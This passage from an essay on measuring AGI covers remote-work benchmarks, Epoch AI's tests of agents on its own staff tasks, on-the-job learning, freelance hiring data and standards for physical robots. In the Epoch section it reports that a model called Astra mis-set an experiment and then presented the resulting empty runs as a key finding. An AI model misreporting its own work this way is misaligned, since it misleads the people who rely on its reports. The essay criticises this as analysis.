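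The kind of work mattered more. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game fairly quickly, but the models couldn't do either. They took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. Completing half of the projects therefore wouldn't show that a model could do any given 11-hour job half the time, so the index's median of 11.5 hours isn't a time horizon.

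METR's assumption could still hold within a single kind of work. A two-hour animation might be easier for an AI than a 40-hour one, even if both are easier than a short transcription, and a chart that combined all the projects could hide the difference. The evidence is also limited. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 15 projects and Opus 4.8 on 20, so sorting the projects by length leaves few successes in each group.

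### Why other tests of real work give different scores

At the start of 2026, someone who wanted to know how well GPT-5.2 could do real work could have found three very different answers:

| Test | GPT-5.2's score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 71% | Comparisons in which experts rated its work as good as a professional's or better |
| APEX-Agents | 23% | Tasks on which its work met every requirement |
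| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | Projects on which a client would accept its work |

The model ran with different settings on the different tests, but this can't account for much of a gap between 71% and 2.5%.

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, and experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which typically ask for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's version with a human's without being told which was which. The 71% is OpenAI's own figure. Mazeika and colleagues accept that models were already close to human parity on GDPval, but they describe its contents as tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own index excludes content writing and includes a lot of video and 3D design, so the two tests hardly overlap. Both of GPT-5.2's scores could be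 right, since it could be good at writing memos and bad at making animations.

APEX-Agents, which the training-data company Mercor published in January 2026, focuses on investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its tasks also end in ordinary office documents, but the agent first has to find what it needs among a simulated project's files and messages, whereas GDPval provides the relevant material with each task. A test that supplies the right version of a contract leaves out the work of finding it, which is part of a junior lawyer's job and which agents often get wrong.

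Newer models' scores still vary widely from test to test. In November 2026, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis published a test called GDPx, on which the top score was 12%. That month, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Zvi reports that the same model scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, but 7.2% on the Legal Agent Benchmark.

An agent's score can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the work. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.1, Fable 5.2 scored 89% with credit for partly completed tasks and 55% without it. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, Fable 5.1 and Astra averaged 65% on a marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

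A simplified calculation shows how far apart the two ways of scoring can be. Suppose that every project has ten requirements, that the client rejects the work if even one is missed, and that the agent's chance of meeting each requirement is p, regardless of the others. A marking scheme with partial credit would give the agent an average of p, while the client would accept a share p¹⁰ of the projects:

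| Average mark with partial credit (p) | Share of projects accepted (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|
| 69% | 2.5% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 91.5% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Real requirements differ in difficulty and importance, and clients forgive some faults, so these aren't estimates of any model's quality. But the first three rows match the index's record scores. They show how steady improvement could look like a sudden jump on an accept-or-reject test. Mazeika and colleagues found signs of steady improvement in 2025. When judges compared AI deliverables with each other, newer models generally did better, even though clients would have rejected nearly all of the work.

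The last row shows why further gains may be harder. In this calculation, an agent goes from satisfying clients on 2.5% of projects to 41% by cutting its errors from 31 per hundred requirements to between eight and nine. To reach 99%, it would have to cut them to one per thousand.

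## Why finishing tasks is not holding a job

An agent that satisfied every client on the Remote Labor Index might still be unable to keep a remote job. Each project on the index starts with a finished brief and ends when the work is delivered. An employee often has to work out what needs doing, and has to deal with the consequences of last month's work while doing this month's.

### What a job adds to a task

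*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), describes a task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The AI acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and prepares a quote that a prospective client has asked for, using a spreadsheet of prices and some World Health Organization standards that it can look up online.

Suppose an account manager gets an email from a hospital that is "looking at options for the new wing". He has to ask a few questions to find out whether the hospital wants a quote. The current discount is in a colleague's message, not in the spreadsheet. He needs the warehouse to commit to a delivery date, and he should remember that this hospital refused a leasing deal in the spring. If he has quoted in the wrong currency, he should notice before the client does. In June, when the equipment arrives late,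 the hospital will phone him, and he'll have to fix the problem.

*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a 2025 essay, lists many abilities of this kind, drawing on a discussion among people from AI companies, universities and start-ups. For example, a support specialist at a business-software company has to keep up with bugs as they appear and as engineers fix them. The specialist also has to know when to pass a problem on, whom to ask, and exactly what to ask for to avoid wasting the helper's time. Even planning a child's summer involves chasing people for answers and deciding which facts to check and which to assume.

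The essay opens with a joke that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, before it can reliably plan a weekend trip. A mathematician objected in the comments that proving such a conjecture would require judgement, creativity and a grip on complexity. But AI systems seem able to be strong in some of these abilities and weak in others. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, though he says most feedback from other users was also negative.

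In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) is more impressed, calling Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out dealing with other people and most actual jobs. The remote-worker standard is harder to meet because it includes any dealings with people that a remote employee would handle by email or video call.

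Being accountable for results has a legal side and a practical side. A firm can dismiss an employee or take her to court, but it can't do either to an AI. The standard excludes this legal side, as it excludes laws that require a human signature, but it includes the practical side. For example, someone has to check in April whether January's forecast was right, and change the method if it wasn't. An agent that stops work when it submits a file won't do this unless a person thinks to assign it as another task.

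### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI began testing AI agents on its own staff's work in February 2026, when Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand over his job to them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes his method, which was to pick tasks that people do regularly at work, judge how well AI does them, and repeat this as models improve. The agents failed every task, but Ho still forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

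Epoch then expanded the idea into a series, the Epoch Automation Reports. For the October 2026 edition, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do.

Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch would evaluate in an employee's work. A model's score was the share of rubric items its output met, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65%.

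Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier items and missed the harder ones. When planning research, for example, the models came up with promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

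In one task, the model Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It had to choose a token budget, which limits how much text each model can produce, and it set the budget so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. The mistake was ordinary, but Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who saw so many empty runs would probably have suspected the setup, raised the limit and run them again.

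A manager who read only Astra's conclusions would have been misled without any sign of the error. To catch it, she would have had to check the individual runs, which is much of the work she was hoping to delegate. A rubric score hides this kind of error because a write-up can earn marks for clarity, organisation and formatting even when its main finding is wrong.

Fable 5.1 failed in a different way when asked to make a graphic. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, its chart contained too much information to be readable. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that require judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

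Epoch dropped one small task, making a basic chart, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks once a model can do them lowers the average score, so a flat score in later editions wouldn't necessarily mean that progress had stopped.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the four other models all failed to meet the employee standard, although the six included the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

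The tests cover one small research organisation, and a rubric written by its staff will partly reflect their taste. The pass mark is also severe, since editors send people's drafts back for revision too. The fairest test would measure how much more correction the AI's work needs than a competent colleague's. Astra's experiment would fail that test as well, because if a colleague reported her own setup error as a discovery, others would have to check her work closely for some time.

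### Would perfect benchmark scores mean automated professions?

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, and found that all three test an AI in one shot. The AI receives a single prompt, works alone and submits its output, whereas people at work go back and forth to settle what is wanted. APEX-Agents does require the agent to search for its material. In one task, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law, using a file system that also contains another client's documents and privacy laws from outside the EU. But even this task isn't tied to any company's policies, processes or strategy.

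They concluded that a model with top scores would change how professionals work without replacing them. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking the results, as programmers already do with coding agents.

Suppose a consultant spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on well-specified tasks and the other 16 talking to clients, deciding what to do next and dealing with the consequences. An AI with perfect benchmark scores takes over all the tasks, but she needs six hours a week to write its instructions and check its work. What used to take her 40 hours now takes 22, so she can do about 1.8 times as much, or her firm could do the same work with 55 consultants instead of 100. However good the AI became at the tasks, the firm would still need consultants for the rest of the job.

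The argument shows only that we can't tell from the benchmarks whether a model could do the other 16 hours of work, not that it couldn't. To find out, we need tests that include some of the messier work, and Epoch's later results come closest to that. Between February and November, the record on the Remote Labor Index reportedly rose about tenfold, yet no model could meet the standard for an Epoch employee. We would expect this pattern from Brand and Burnham's argument.

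It is less clear that the models failed for the reasons Brand and Burnham gave. Epoch had specified the tasks fairly well, and the models failed because they judged poorly. Astra's mistake about its experiment didn't come from a company policy missing from the prompt, and Fable 5.1 had been given the style examples. If these failures are typical, better judgement might improve benchmark scores and job performance together, and the gap between the two could close faster than the argument suggests.

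The argument is also weaker for freelancers than for employees. Brand and Burnham accept that a self-contained brief is more realistic for freelance work, which comes with much less context. The task is most of the job for someone who is paid to make one animation and never hears from the client again.

### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at the job without anyone retraining her, but a language model usually doesn't, because its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed after training. Anything a user says later goes into the context window, the text the model can consider at one time. When the session ends, the model loses that text unless the scaffold has saved it.

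Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gave this as his main reason for expecting slower progress in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He had spent many hours trying to use models for his own production work, such as tidying transcripts. Their first attempts were passable, but he couldn't coach them to improve. He argued that people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one, who must play from the notes alone.

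Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that October that it would take about a decade to make agents work properly. One of his reasons was that you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. He compared the context window to a person's memory of the day so far, and said that models have no equivalent of sleep, when the brain turns some of the day into lasting knowledge. He also named other shortcomings, including models' limited skill at using computers.

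The reply is that longer context windows, memory files and retraining may be enough between them. Each has a different weakness.

A context window can hold a lot of text, but far less than a person thinks over a career. Aschenbrenner estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of roughly 240,000 tokens in a working week. At that rate, a million-token window would hold roughly four weeks of thought, and a year of 46 working weeks would need 11 million tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates what a model would need, because people forget most of what they think, and an employee can do well by remembering only the few relevant pages from last year.

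Memory files are an attempt to keep those few pages. The agent writes notes as it works and reads them at the start of the next session. For a simple fact, such as a client wanting invoices in euros, a one-line note works as well as a memory. Notes are less useful for skills that nobody can put into words, as in Patel's saxophone example. The agent also has to recognise which details will matter months later.

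Retraining changes the weights, so it could in principle build up skills as well as facts. But it usually takes many examples, whereas a colleague might need one correction, and it can damage the model's existing abilities. A developer could also combine what thousands of copies had learned in different offices into a single model, which no human workforce can do. Patel expects AI to improve very quickly once this works. He disagrees with the optimists more about when that will happen than about what will follow.

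The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. The best evidence for the reply is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, where its score rose sharply once the scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning. That improvement didn't require a new kind of model. However, the test uses short puzzles, and it is harder to remember what a client said months ago than what was just tried in a puzzle.

Epoch's cluttered chart, however, suggests that memory isn't the whole problem. Fable 5.1 had examples of Epoch's style in the task itself, but it failed to work out from them what good charts have in common. A larger memory wouldn't help a model that can't learn enough from the examples it already has.

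Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers behind the Remote Labor Index, said the two main limits on AI agents are poor visual understanding and a lack of long-term memory. He said agents can't learn from their mistakes over a project lasting weeks and don't retain the client's feedback, according to Finance.ua's *Чи здатний штучний інтелект замінити фрілансерів*, which cites a January 2026 Washington Post report. The rise in the index since then doesn't show that developers have fixed the memory problem, because the agents on the index never hear from the client.

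The participants in the 2025 discussion broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last problems to be solved, and that solving them would take significant changes in how models are built. That view now looks too confident for facts and instructions, which agents can retain fairly well with notes and preserved context, but it remains plausible for skill and taste. None of these tests follows an agent through several months in one job, with the same colleagues and corrections it is supposed to absorb, so they can't show whether existing methods would be enough for the year of work that a strict version of the remote-worker standard requires.

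### What freelance hiring shows

If AI could displace people just by being good at tasks, freelancers should be affected early, because their contracts are closest to self-contained tasks. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) looks for one sign of this on Upwork, which is whether clients now care less about who does the work. If AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, their output becomes more alike, and clients might start to choose between them mostly on price.

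They followed 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022, covering 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. The analysis went in four steps:

1. A language model turned the text of each freelancer's profile into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, so that Siddiq and Zhang didn't have to decide in advance which qualifications matter.
2. A statistical model predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win in a quarter from the profile, the client feedback and the posted hourly rate.
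3. A method called Shapley values divided each prediction among its ingredients. This showed how much depended on signals of human capital, such as education, experience and ratings, and how much on price.
4. Siddiq and Zhang compared how these contributions changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 in job categories with more and less exposure to AI. Anything that affected all of Upwork equally, such as a recession, cancels out of the comparison.

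In the most exposed categories, the importance of human capital signals fell by about 7.8% relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. These effects grew over the period. Freelancers with strong signals also lost more of their advantage in exposed categories, and demand there moved further towards cheaper workers.

These are modest shifts in what predicts hiring, not losses of jobs or pay. They may also have occurred because clients trust profiles less now that AI can polish them, even if good freelancers still do much better work than poor ones. Siddiq and Zhang cite research showing that AI made it harder for employers to tell strong applicants from weak ones by their cover letters. Ratings from past clients are harder to polish, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the two supporting results would fit either explanation.

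The data have gaps as well. Siddiq and Zhang took the profiles and hourly rates from a single snapshot in March 2026, so they didn't see exactly what clients saw in 2021. Freelancers who had closed their accounts by then are missing, and these may include the people AI hurt most. The data also don't include job postings, so they miss work that a client gave to a chatbot instead of advertising. Siddiq and Zhang cite earlier research that found fewer postings for jobs that AI could easily automate.

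The UCLA Anderson Review, their business school's magazine, suggests that the findings would also apply to the much larger number of people who work for an employer. That is a big step, because a client who buys one logo can treat designers as interchangeable, but an employer who replaces a designer after five years also loses what that designer knows about the company.

Upwork's own figures suggest that the market is splitting. Upwork (2026) reported in July that contracts for generative AI and creative production had grown by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract had fallen by 13%. This implies that freelancers' total earnings from such work rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87). The fall per contract could mean lower rates or smaller jobs. Freelancers doing more complex work with AI earned 45% more. Upwork makes its money from freelancing, so it has reason to publish good news about it.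 People who were already doing well may also have been the first to take on complex AI work.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, also found that clients were asking freelancers for AI in more kinds of work and for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers, and clients may have had bigger projects in mind before they thought of using AI. But larger projects with a wider mix of skills are what one would expect if AI had become good at separate tasks and clients still needed a person to connect them.

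Hiring data can't show how long that need will last, because they measure adoption rather than capability. Clients would hire more people to set up AI systems even if those systems were about to become able to run the whole project themselves.

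## What physical AGI would have to do

People can't do most jobs from home. A standard for physical AGI has to cover those jobs, from bricklaying to nursing, as precisely as the remote-worker standard covers remote ones. It also has to account for two problems that rarely arise in remote work. A robot that works well in one kitchen may fail in the next, and its mistakes can injure people.

### A standard for bodily work

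Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) draws on interviews with robotics experts to explain why robots can't yet match human workers. People can do many kinds of tasks and easily learn new ones on the job. They can spend hours rebuilding a car engine, whereas the most impressive robot demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes at most. To compete, robots would also have to run for hours without breaking down, be cheap enough to make and repair, and be extremely safe around people.

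These requirements suggest a standard to match the one for remote work. Like that one, it is a synthesis.

An AI system meets the physical standard if it meets the remote-worker standard and could also, with robot bodies that already exist, fill at least 99% of the other jobs that existed in 2023, counted by the number of people who held them, on these conditions:

1. It does each job for a year at least as well as a competent worker, including the parts that take hours or days.
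2. It works in places it hasn't seen before. The employer shows it round like a new colleague but doesn't rebuild the workplace for it.
3. It keeps up with the pace of the job, and its total cost, including the robot, repairs, computing and human help, is no higher than the cost of employing the worker.
4. It injures people and damages property no more often than the worker would.
5. Nobody steers it. It can ask for help about as often as a new colleague would.
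6. The same AI system does all the jobs, though it may use different bodies for different jobs.

As with remote work, the standard sets aside laws and prejudices against machines. The robots have to exist, but there needn't be enough of them to staff the economy. The remaining 1% leaves room for jobs that people value because a human does them. Sprinters, for example, aren't about to lose their jobs to robots, even though one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a competition in Beijing in 2026, faster than any person has.

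A robot's speed affects the cost of its work. Suppose a robot costs $60,000, lasts three years and needs $10,000 a year for repairs and computing. If it works 2,000 hours a year, it costs $15 an hour. But if it takes three hours to do what a person does in one, that work costs $45. Running the robot for 6,000 hours a year, including nights and weekends, would bring the cost back to $15, provided it didn't wear out sooner. That might suit a warehouse, but not a restaurant, where a robot waiter would have to keep up with customers at mealtimes.

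The safety condition may be the hardest to verify. Suppose a human care worker seriously injures a client once in 1,000 years of work. To show with 95% confidence that a robot is no worse, 3,000 robots would have to work for a year without seriously injuring anyone. In The Standard's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026), John Black of Brain Corp, whose robots do specific tasks such as cleaning floors, said that the newer, more general AI systems for robots are "nowhere close to reaching the safety levels required", partly because even the people who build these systems can't fully see why the systems act as they do.

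### The coffee test and its rivals

The best-known test of a general-purpose robot comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to Assembly Magazine, he challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee. In the usual version, which a betting market on Manifold uses, the house is unfamiliar, and the robot has to find the kitchen, the tools and the ingredients. The unfamiliar house is the test's main strength, because developers can't set it up in advance as they could a bench for building the model car that Metaculus requires.

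The coffee test covers only one task, which a developer could have a robot practise in thousands of kitchens. A robot that passed might still be unable to wash the cup. The test also sets no limit on time, cost or breakages, and no minimum success rate across different houses.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed a much broader test in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They thought Alan Turing's original test of conversation wrongly treated language as the pinnacle of intelligence. Their "embodied Turing test" compares how machines and animals interact with the world. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

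This gives researchers goals that fall short of human ability, and it tests skills that come so easily to people that they rarely notice them. But it doesn't test whether a machine can do useful work. A machine that moved exactly like a squirrel could still be no use to an employer. Nor would a very useful robot necessarily move like any animal. Even in the human version, judges would compare behaviour, not the cost or quality of a job.

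In Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025), a recorded talk, Nvidia robotics researcher Jim Fan describes a test that judges a robot only by the result. The goal, as the investment firm Radical Ventures describes it, is that after a large party leaves your home in a mess, you can go to work and come back to a clean house with dinner ready. Humanoid Guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026) gives his shorter version: "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task."

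Cleaning up after a party takes hours and involves many different tasks, so this test is much closer to a job than making coffee is. But someone who sees only the result can't tell whether the robot cost fifty times as much as a cleaner or whether a person was controlling it all day. The test also poorly fits work done directly on a person, such as helping someone out of the bath, because a care worker has to be gentle throughout as well as leave the person dry.

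A better test could follow the one Andrew Ng proposed for remote work. Judges could draw in-person jobs at random, send the robot to workplaces its developers had never seen, and have a supervisor there train it for several days. They would record its results, time, costs, requests for help and accidents.

### What a human operator can show

A robot can fail at a task because of its hardware or because of the AI that controls it. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, helps show which. If a skilled operator can complete the task with the robot, the hardware is good enough for that task, so when the same robot fails at it alone, the failure is caused by the AI.

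Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, made this comparison with a wheeled robot that had no arms. They asked language models to use the robot for six butter-delivery tasks, including finding the delivery packages, working out which one held the butter, noticing that the customer had moved, and waiting until the customer had taken the butter. Three people then steered the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

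The people completed 95% of the tasks on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. Hardware can therefore account for at most 5 points of the model's 60-point shortfall, and the AI for at least 55. When the customer wasn't in the expected place, the people always noticed and asked where to go, but the models never did. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and docked at its charger six seconds later. These models date from 2025. The robot didn't have to grasp anything, so the result concerns planning and social sense, not dexterity.

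Two experiments with robots that do have to handle objects gave very different gaps:

| Robot and tasks | With a person steering | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, six delivery tasks (*Butter-Bench*) | 95% | 40% |
| Robot arm, three tabletop tasks (*SAPS*) | 93–98%, with the person and the AI sharing control | 27% |
| Humanoid, putting a bottle in a box (*Teleopit*) | 96% | 90–95% |

*SAPS* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, on a robot arm. On its own, the model moved a marker in 50% of attempts, closed a drawer in 25% and opened a cabinet in 5%. When a person shared control, the arm nearly always succeeded, so it was physically capable of all three tasks.

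*Teleopit* (2026) reports that AI systems did almost as well as a human operator at using a robot to put a bottle in a box. The operator succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts, and two AI systems trained on recordings of those 96 successes then succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20. Their training covered only this task in this setting, though they also managed some bottles of other shapes. Much of what AI lacks for physical AGI is therefore the ability to do each task in each new place without a hundred demonstrations.

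An operator's failure is harder to interpret, because the steering system may be at fault, so an operator's success rate is only a lower limit on what the hardware can do. One common method copies the position of the operator's fingers onto the robot's hand. Operators who used it in *TypeTele* (2025) never managed to cut paper with scissors, use a spray bottle or grasp two objects at once. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) found that none of the older steering systems it tested could reliably install a light bulb or drive a nail, but with a new system operators could record 50 demonstrations of each task.

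Teleoperation is also slow. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), a person picked up a pen in about 7 seconds, apparently by hand, while the fastest teleoperation system took 31. Both succeeded every time. *TouchBridge* (2026) found that recording a demonstration by teleoperation took 82 seconds on average, seven times as long as recording a person doing the task directly. A robot could therefore pass on success rate but fail badly on speed. Some of the delay probably comes from working through cameras and controls, which an AI might handle better than a human operator.

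Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough to tend a bar but the software wasn't, so Tesla apparently hired people to steer the robots. A demonstration with human operators provides evidence about the robots' hardware but almost none about AI.

### Steering a robot from home

Teleoperation also creates a hard case for the remote-worker standard. Someone who steers a robot over the internet has a remote job, since everything she sees and does passes through a computer. A system that could do every remote job would therefore be able to run robots. People already do similar work for pay. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids,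 though not necessarily from home.

AI agents have begun to do this too. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares a language model that controls a robot to a puppeteer and argues that any robot with an internet connection could become a tool for such models. He expects this approach to spread intelligence among robots much faster than building a separate AI for each kind of robot would.

*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts an interface designed for human operators. The agent views the scene on a screen and moves a virtual gripper to the target position for the real one. It can inspect and adjust that position repeatedly before telling the robot to move. Then it looks at the result and plans the next movement. On six simulated tasks, OpenAI's agent succeeded 38% of the time with a small model, 73% with a larger one and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Astra also succeeded in 24 of 25 trials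 with a real robot, on jobs such as folding a towel and pulling a lamp chain.

These tasks let the agent stop and think. Hu and colleagues say their system is slow and expensive and couldn't catch a ball. Costs can be high even in simulation. Wang, Dang and colleagues (*JustRUA*, 2026) improved the scaffold through which Astra controls a two-armed robot until Astra succeeded in 43% of attempts. Each attempt cost at least $12.53 for what works out at no more than 20 seconds of robot movement. That is about $29 per success.

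Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, while language models can give one every few seconds. Human operators couldn't send commands that fast either. Operators and language models both have to leave balance to a controller in the robot and steer at a higher level, so this limit doesn't stop an AI from doing the operator's job.

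Because of this overlap, a digital AGI that can do every remote job as well as a person could also take the place of a robot's human operator. If robots existed that a person could steer through nearly every in-person job at a worker's speed, cost and level of safety, physical AGI would then have arrived. On this reading, the gap between digital and physical AGI is only the wait for suitable robot bodies. The slow operators described above suggest that such bodies, or good enough ways to steer them, don't yet exist.

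Excluding jobs in which a person controls a machine's movements from moment to moment would avoid the overlap, but the boundary would be hard to draw. The rule would exclude someone who drives a crane from home and include someone who programs the crane's movements an hour ahead. An agent that sets a gripper's next position falls between the two.

Keeping these jobs and accepting the overlap is simpler. They hardly affect the result, because very few remote workers steered robots in 2023, so a system could fail at every such job and still reach 99%. Meeting the remote-worker standard therefore doesn't prove that a system can run robots. Judges should test that ability separately and publish the result, since it would show how much of physical AGI was already in place.

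### Does intelligence need a body?

Steven Zucker, a computer scientist at Yale, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that there is "widespread agreement" that embodiment, or having a body, is a key and perhaps necessary component of general intelligence. He suggests that people may believe this because animals are so successful and language models have been frustrating.

Needing a body to act is different from needing one to learn. A surgeon who loses the use of her hands can no longer operate, but she still knows how and can teach others. Physical AGI obviously needs a body to act. The disputed claim is that even an AI accountant would need one to learn from. The case for it rests on four premises:

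1. General intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world, such as what falls, what breaks and what causes what.
2. Text doesn't contain enough of this knowledge, because people rarely write down what everyone can see.
3. A system can therefore acquire it only from sensory data.
4. The data has to come from the system's own body, because it learns about cause and effect by acting and seeing what happens.

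Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, is the best-known defender of the first three. He often compares language models with a young child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain two megabytes a second, she has received about 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million), roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Much of what she sees is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates how much she has to learn from, but she still understands a great deal about objects before she can read.

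LeCun's argument supports training AI on sensory data, but it doesn't establish the fourth premise, because recorded video would supply such data without giving the system a body.

The first premise is plausible even for remote work. An agent that designs a bathroom has to understand that the door must open without hitting the bath. The second is harder to assess because developers now train models on images as well as text, and they don't publish everything they use. Recent models know more about the physical world than the premise suggests. Hu and colleagues asked agents to balance two blocks side by side on a third. Every agent worked out that turning the bottom block by 45 degrees would give the others more support, but most failed because they couldn't place the blocks accurately enough. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra scored 29 out of 100 on a benchmark of simulated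 robot tasks, ahead of the best system trained specifically to control robots, which scored 25. GPT-5.5 had scored 1.

Other results support the case for embodiment. In the experiments by Berman and colleagues, every model failed to guide a four-legged robot once round an office. Some couldn't tell whether the robot had turned a corner, and Grok 4.1 Fast steered it towards the target's reflection in a glass door. A toddler, who has spent much of her life walking around, wouldn't get lost in this way, but that doesn't show that models need a body to learn. In *Butter-Bench*, a version of Gemini trained specifically for reasoning about robots scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the specialised version may have been built on a smaller model.

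People with severe paralysis are the usual counterexample to the fourth premise. Stephen Hawking did much of his best-known physics after losing most of his movement to motor neurone disease. But he had two decades of ordinary bodily experience first, so his case shows only that a mind can keep working after most movement is lost. People who have never been able to walk or use their hands are better evidence. Some of them have learned to speak, study and work like anyone else, which shows that general intelligence can develop without manual skill. But they can still see, hear and feel, and they can affect their surroundings by asking other people to do things, so their cases don't show that intelligence could develop without any senses or any way of acting.

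An agent on a computer can act and learn about cause and effect without a body, for example by running a program, seeing it crash and trying something else. It can also learn from other bodies. In *TouchBridge*, robots trained on recordings of people succeeded 72.5% of the time, close to the 77.5% for robots trained on recordings of teleoperated robots. This counts against the fourth premise even for physical skills, where the premise should be most convincing.

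Astra's ability to solve research-level mathematics problems shows that at least one demanding kind of reasoning doesn't require a body. Defenders of embodiment can reply that mathematics is where a body should matter least, and that agents' poor judgement at work shows what they are missing. Their case would be stronger if they explained which remote jobs agents will remain unable to do without a body, and why video, software and other people's recorded experience can't substitute for one. Until someone explains this, the need for a body is a good reason to expect physical AGI to take longer, but a weak reason to think digital AGI can't arrive first.

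## How general-purpose robots learn and how well they work

Factory robots have welded and lifted for decades by repeating movements that engineers programmed. This doesn't work in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the cups are never in quite the same place. Most developers building robots for such settings now use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. These robots often succeed at familiar tasks in more than nine attempts out of ten, but they do much worse at new tasks and at chores that last several minutes.

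### From camera image to movement

Google introduced the term with RT-2, announced in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola beside photographs of celebrities and asked the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. RT-2 received the request with a picture from the robot's camera and output numbers that specified where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how far it should open. The robot moved a few inches and sent a new picture, and the model output new numbers. A simple task could take dozens of these rounds.

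Newer models produce a short run of movements at a time. The start-up Physical Intelligence, which five former Google roboticists co-founded, makes the best-documented series. Its π0.7 model, as Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*, works in a loop:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, photograph the scene. The model also gets a few earlier frames and the current positions of the robot's joints.
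2. A person or a second model gives an instruction for the next step, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
3. The larger part of the model, which began as an ordinary model of images and text, interprets all of this. A smaller part, the action expert, then outputs 50 consecutive movement commands.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model replaces the rest with a new run based on fresh images.

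Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so each run covers one second, of which the robot uses at most half. If a cup starts to tip, the robot can respond almost at once.

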